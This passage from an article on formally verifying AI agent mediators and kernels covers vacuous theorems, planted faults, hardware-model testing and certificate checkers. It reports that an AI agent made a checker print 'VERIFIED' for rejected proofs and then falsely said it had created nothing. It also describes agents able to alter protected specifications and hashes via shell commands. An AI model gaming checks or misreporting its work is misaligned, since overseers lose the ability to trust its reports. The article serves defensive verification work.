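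An assumption can also make a theorem vacuous. The xv6 project had a theorem that the file system survives power failures, and Rocq had accepted its proof. But the theorem assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk every time, so it did not cover a disk that a crash had left half-written. An agent had recorded in a design document that the theorem was vacuous, but the note was in a long list of details that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of the problem near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to archive the notes on finished work and it replied that crash safety wasn't finished. The current theorem covers files that persist after the power goes off.

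The same mistake would be easy to make with a mediator. Suppose a policy permits one email to Alice, and the theorem assumes that *left* is 1 whenever the mediator starts. If the mediator sends the email, crashes and restarts, the agent can send another without contradicting the theorem.

Axioms are a third danger, because a false one can make any statement provable. The xv6 agent, for example, got past a kernel bug by adding an axiom. For the finished xv6 theorem, Rocq's *Print Assumptions* command lists three axioms. One is a standard principle of logic about when two functions are equal, and the processor model needs the other two for a pair of instructions that coordinate access to memory. Other tools also let users skip a proof, such as with *sorry* in Isabelle and *assume* in Verus. A buyer should ask for a complete, program-generated list of axioms and skipped proofs, with a reason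 for each entry.

### Three gates and an empty list

A specification that demands something should stop verifying when somebody damages it. Moon and Varshney use this idea to test specifications written by language models. Before the final run of Dafny, each specification has to pass three gates:

1. **Resolution.** Dafny can parse the specification and check its types within 30 seconds.
2. **Vacuity.** The pipeline cuts the invariant down to the condition that the data is well formed, and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Dafny must now reject the result.
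3. **Discrimination.** A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file. Dafny must reject this version too.

The main theorem and the trusted definitions stay the same throughout. In the single-email example, the second gate would remove the invariant "*tried* plus *left* equals 1", and the proof that *tried* never exceeds 1 should then fail. If Dafny still accepted the proof, the theorem could not depend on how the mediator counts.

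All three gates missed a fault that Moon and Varshney call silent abstention. Their pipeline fills in a fixed template whose fields record the effects that the policy restricts. The template suited the file-reading agent but had no field for what the document-lookup agent does. In an experiment, the language model that writes the policy could also read the implementation. It detected the mismatch and never wrote to the template's field.

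The safety statement was then about an empty list. For example, "every recorded read is inside the workspace" is true of an empty list no matter what the agent reads. Dafny accepted the proof. The gates could not detect the problem because they damage only the invariant and the lemmas, and the safety statement was a corollary.

When the language model was not given the implementation, it used the template's field to stand for the agent's own data, and the resulting statement was not vacuous. This is some evidence for hiding the code from whoever writes the policy, though it comes from one small agent. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that every safety statement refers to something that can occur. A buyer can do a simple version of this check by asking for a run in which each restricted effect appears in the record.

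### Faults planted on purpose

An analyser can be wrong as well as a specification. To test BINSEC/CODEX, Nicole and colleagues added four backdoors to EducRTOS, each as a new system call. The calls let a program

- jump to any address with the kernel's privilege,
- give the kernel's privilege to user code,
- write to any address,
- extend its own memory into the kernel's.

The BINSEC/CODEX team also planted three bugs that could crash the kernel: a read from an arbitrary address, an illegal instruction and a possible division by zero. The analysis failed or raised an alarm each time, so none of the faulty kernels passed. It also proved all 96 ordinary builds, which shows that it was not simply rejecting every kernel. While writing EducRTOS, the team used the analysis to find unplanned faults too, including one that tests had missed, a wrong check on the number of system calls.

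Seven faults are few for a 41,000-line analyser, and all seven are obvious. A mistake in how the analyser handles one rare instruction would show up only in a program that uses that instruction.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports a larger test on three proof checkers and 14 example programs, all written in Rust and verified with Verus. A tool made 500 small changes to the verified code, such as swapping two arguments or deleting a statement. Of the 492 versions that compiled, Verus rejected 396. Many of the other 96 were harmless, for example because they only made a checker reject more proofs.

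The serious changes that Verus failed to reject were in the code that reports the result. Philipp's project also included six hand-written changes to that code, and Verus initially accepted all six. One of these made the program print "verified" for every proof it rejected. The checking code was still correct, but the proof stopped just before the program printed its answer. Once the proof also covered the choice of which answer to print, Verus rejected all 23 changes of this kind. A mediator has a similar weak point where the dispatcher acts on the decision to allow or deny a call.

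For the small mail core, useful planted faults would include these:

| Change to the mail core | What should fail |
|---|---|
| Ignore the "cc" line | Proof of the policy |
| Write an eleventh recipient into space for ten | Proof of memory safety |
| Raise the counter only after the mail tool reports success | Proof of the limit of 50 emails |
| Allow line breaks in the subject | Proof of the policy, if it covers how mail programs read headers |

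If every proof still succeeds after one of these changes, the vendor's proofs do not cover that fault.

### Models compared with real machines

The xv6 theorem covers everything that its model of the machine can do, so it applies to a real computer only if the model allows everything that the computer does. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested this in three steps:

1. They wrote short assembly programs that each leave a result in one 4-kilobyte page of memory.
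2. They ran the programs on a reference machine and collected the pages. Programs in which several cores compete for memory can produce several different pages.
3. For each page, they proved in Rocq that the model can produce it too.

If the model leaves an operation undefined, the test counts as passed, because the xv6 theorem separately proves that the kernel never performs such an operation.

The 77 tests compared the model with three reference machines: the emulator QEMU, a StarFive VisionFive 2 board, and a software simulation of the CVA6 processor design. They revealed 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, such as different register contents at start-up, but others affected the proof. The model completed disk requests in order, whereas QEMU could reorder them, so both the model and the proof of the disk driver had to change. The first model also made every memory write visible to all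 cores at once, which QEMU did not do.

At least two discrepancies remain. In one, the official RISC-V model discards an entry from the processor's store of recent address translations in a situation where QEMU keeps it, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover this QEMU behavior. The tests reduce the risk of such gaps but cannot rule out others.

The proofs themselves exposed two further faults, one of them in the official RISC-V model. Processors mark a page-table entry when a program uses the page. The model wrote this mark without checking that the entry was still valid, so one core could restore an entry that another had just cleared. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found this fault because they could not complete a proof about page tables, and the model's developers agreed that it was a fault.

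The second fault was in the tool that translates the model into Lean. In the original model, a condition "A and B" skips B if A is false. The Lean version evaluated B anyway and applied any changes B makes to the machine. Proofs in Lean would therefore have been about a slightly different processor.

A failed proof reveals an error in the hardware model only if the error makes the proof harder. If the model omits something dangerous that the hardware does, the proof gets easier, and only a comparison with the real machine is likely to reveal the omission. For a mediator that runs as an ordinary process, the equivalent check compares the real behavior of system calls with their descriptions. A vendor should also run each tool in a sandbox and compare its effects with its declaration.

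### Proofs and checkers that nobody has read

AI agents can now write more proofs than people can read, and the verifiers that check them are sometimes wrong. Verus, for example, turns a program and its specification into queries for z3, a widely used solver, and accepts the program if z3 finds every query "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists. Anyone can check a counterexample, but an "unsatisfiable" result comes with nothing to inspect.

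Philipp proposes to accept such an answer only with a certificate that a separate, verified program has checked. A small example has four conditions on *x* and *y*:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

A certificate that no values satisfy all four conditions needs two more steps. Step 5 is the claim that *x* is true, with conditions 1 and 2 listed as hints. If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true, which contradicts condition 2. Step 6 is a contradiction, with step 5 and conditions 3 and 4 listed as hints. Since *x* is true, condition 3 makes *y* true, which contradicts condition 4. The checker follows the hints without searching, so it can be simple enough to verify.

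In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications. Several rules make up for the lack of human review of the code and proofs. Most kinds of certificate have two checkers, one generated from an Isabelle theory and one written in Rust and verified with Verus. Agents may not change a reviewed specification they have to implement. Each result comes with a *trust manifest*, a list of everything it still depends on, and a tool compares the manifest with the code. A separate agent repeats every check from a clean start.

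The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 programs, in about the same time as Verus needed. The programs were 17 small examples and the three Rust checkers, so the result is weak evidence of how many queries from other programs the checkers could certify. The project also found widely used solvers and proof checkers that gave wrong answers. One checker accepted a certificate that a formula had no solution, although the formula had one and the certificate contained no argument.

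A certificate can also be a valid proof of the wrong statement. The solver Sundance received a script that asserted *x* = 1, retracted that assertion, and then asserted *x* = 2. Sundance combined the two assertions and produced a valid proof that they contradict each other. Philipp's checkers for Verus queries therefore read the original query themselves and compare it with the certificate.

Philipp then tested the project's safeguards with planted defects:

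| Planted defect | Number | Accepted at first |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Fault in the last translation step before the solver | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden way to skip a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the result | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers stopped every attack on them, while the ordinary scripts around them let many through. For instance, the protection for specifications blocked edits made with the agents' file editor but not those made with shell commands, the same gap as in OpenCode's Plan mode. One AI agent, instructed to attack the project, changed a checker so it could print "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof. The agent stated in its final report that it had created nothing. The repaired safeguards stopped every defect in the table, but Philipp notes that this doesn't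 show they would stop new variants.

The approach leaves several risks open:

- **The specification may be wrong.** A checker that secretly copies its input elsewhere would still satisfy its theorem, which only concerns what it accepts. Similarly, a theorem about a mediator's emails need not prevent it from writing them to a public log.
- **Verus may misread the program.** Philipp knows of three faults in the version used that let Verus accept a false claim. The solver's answer is correct in these cases, so certifying it does not help.
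- **The agents can reach the safeguards.** Both run under the same user account, so an agent could use a Python script to change a protected file and its recorded hash.
- **The reviewers may share blind spots.** Almost all the agents are the same model, Claude Opus 5.5.

A familiar remedy for the third risk is to run the safeguards under an account that the agents cannot use. Addressing the first risk still requires people who know what the policy should prevent.

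### Questions for the vendor

| Question | Evidence | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is the theorem about? | The formal statement, and a hash that matches the released file | Proofs only about a model or a design |
| Which requests does it cover? | All requests in any order, or a limit that the runtime enforces | A limit that an attacker can exceed |
| Could it be true of any program? | A permitted action that succeeds, and a damaged version that fails to verify | No example of a failed proof |
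| What does it assume? | A list generated by the proof tool, with reasons | A claim that there are no assumptions |
| Can effects avoid the verified code? | A list of routes, and attempts to use them from inside the sandbox | A bare total, like the 123 mediated paths that Son withdrew |
| Does the analyser reject faulty programs? | Results for planted faults, including faults in the policy checks | Results only for correct programs |
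| Does the model match the real system? | Comparison tests, with the discrepancies they found | No tests outside the model |
| Who can change the specification and the checks? | Safeguards outside the agents' control, and an independent rerun | Only the agents' own reports |
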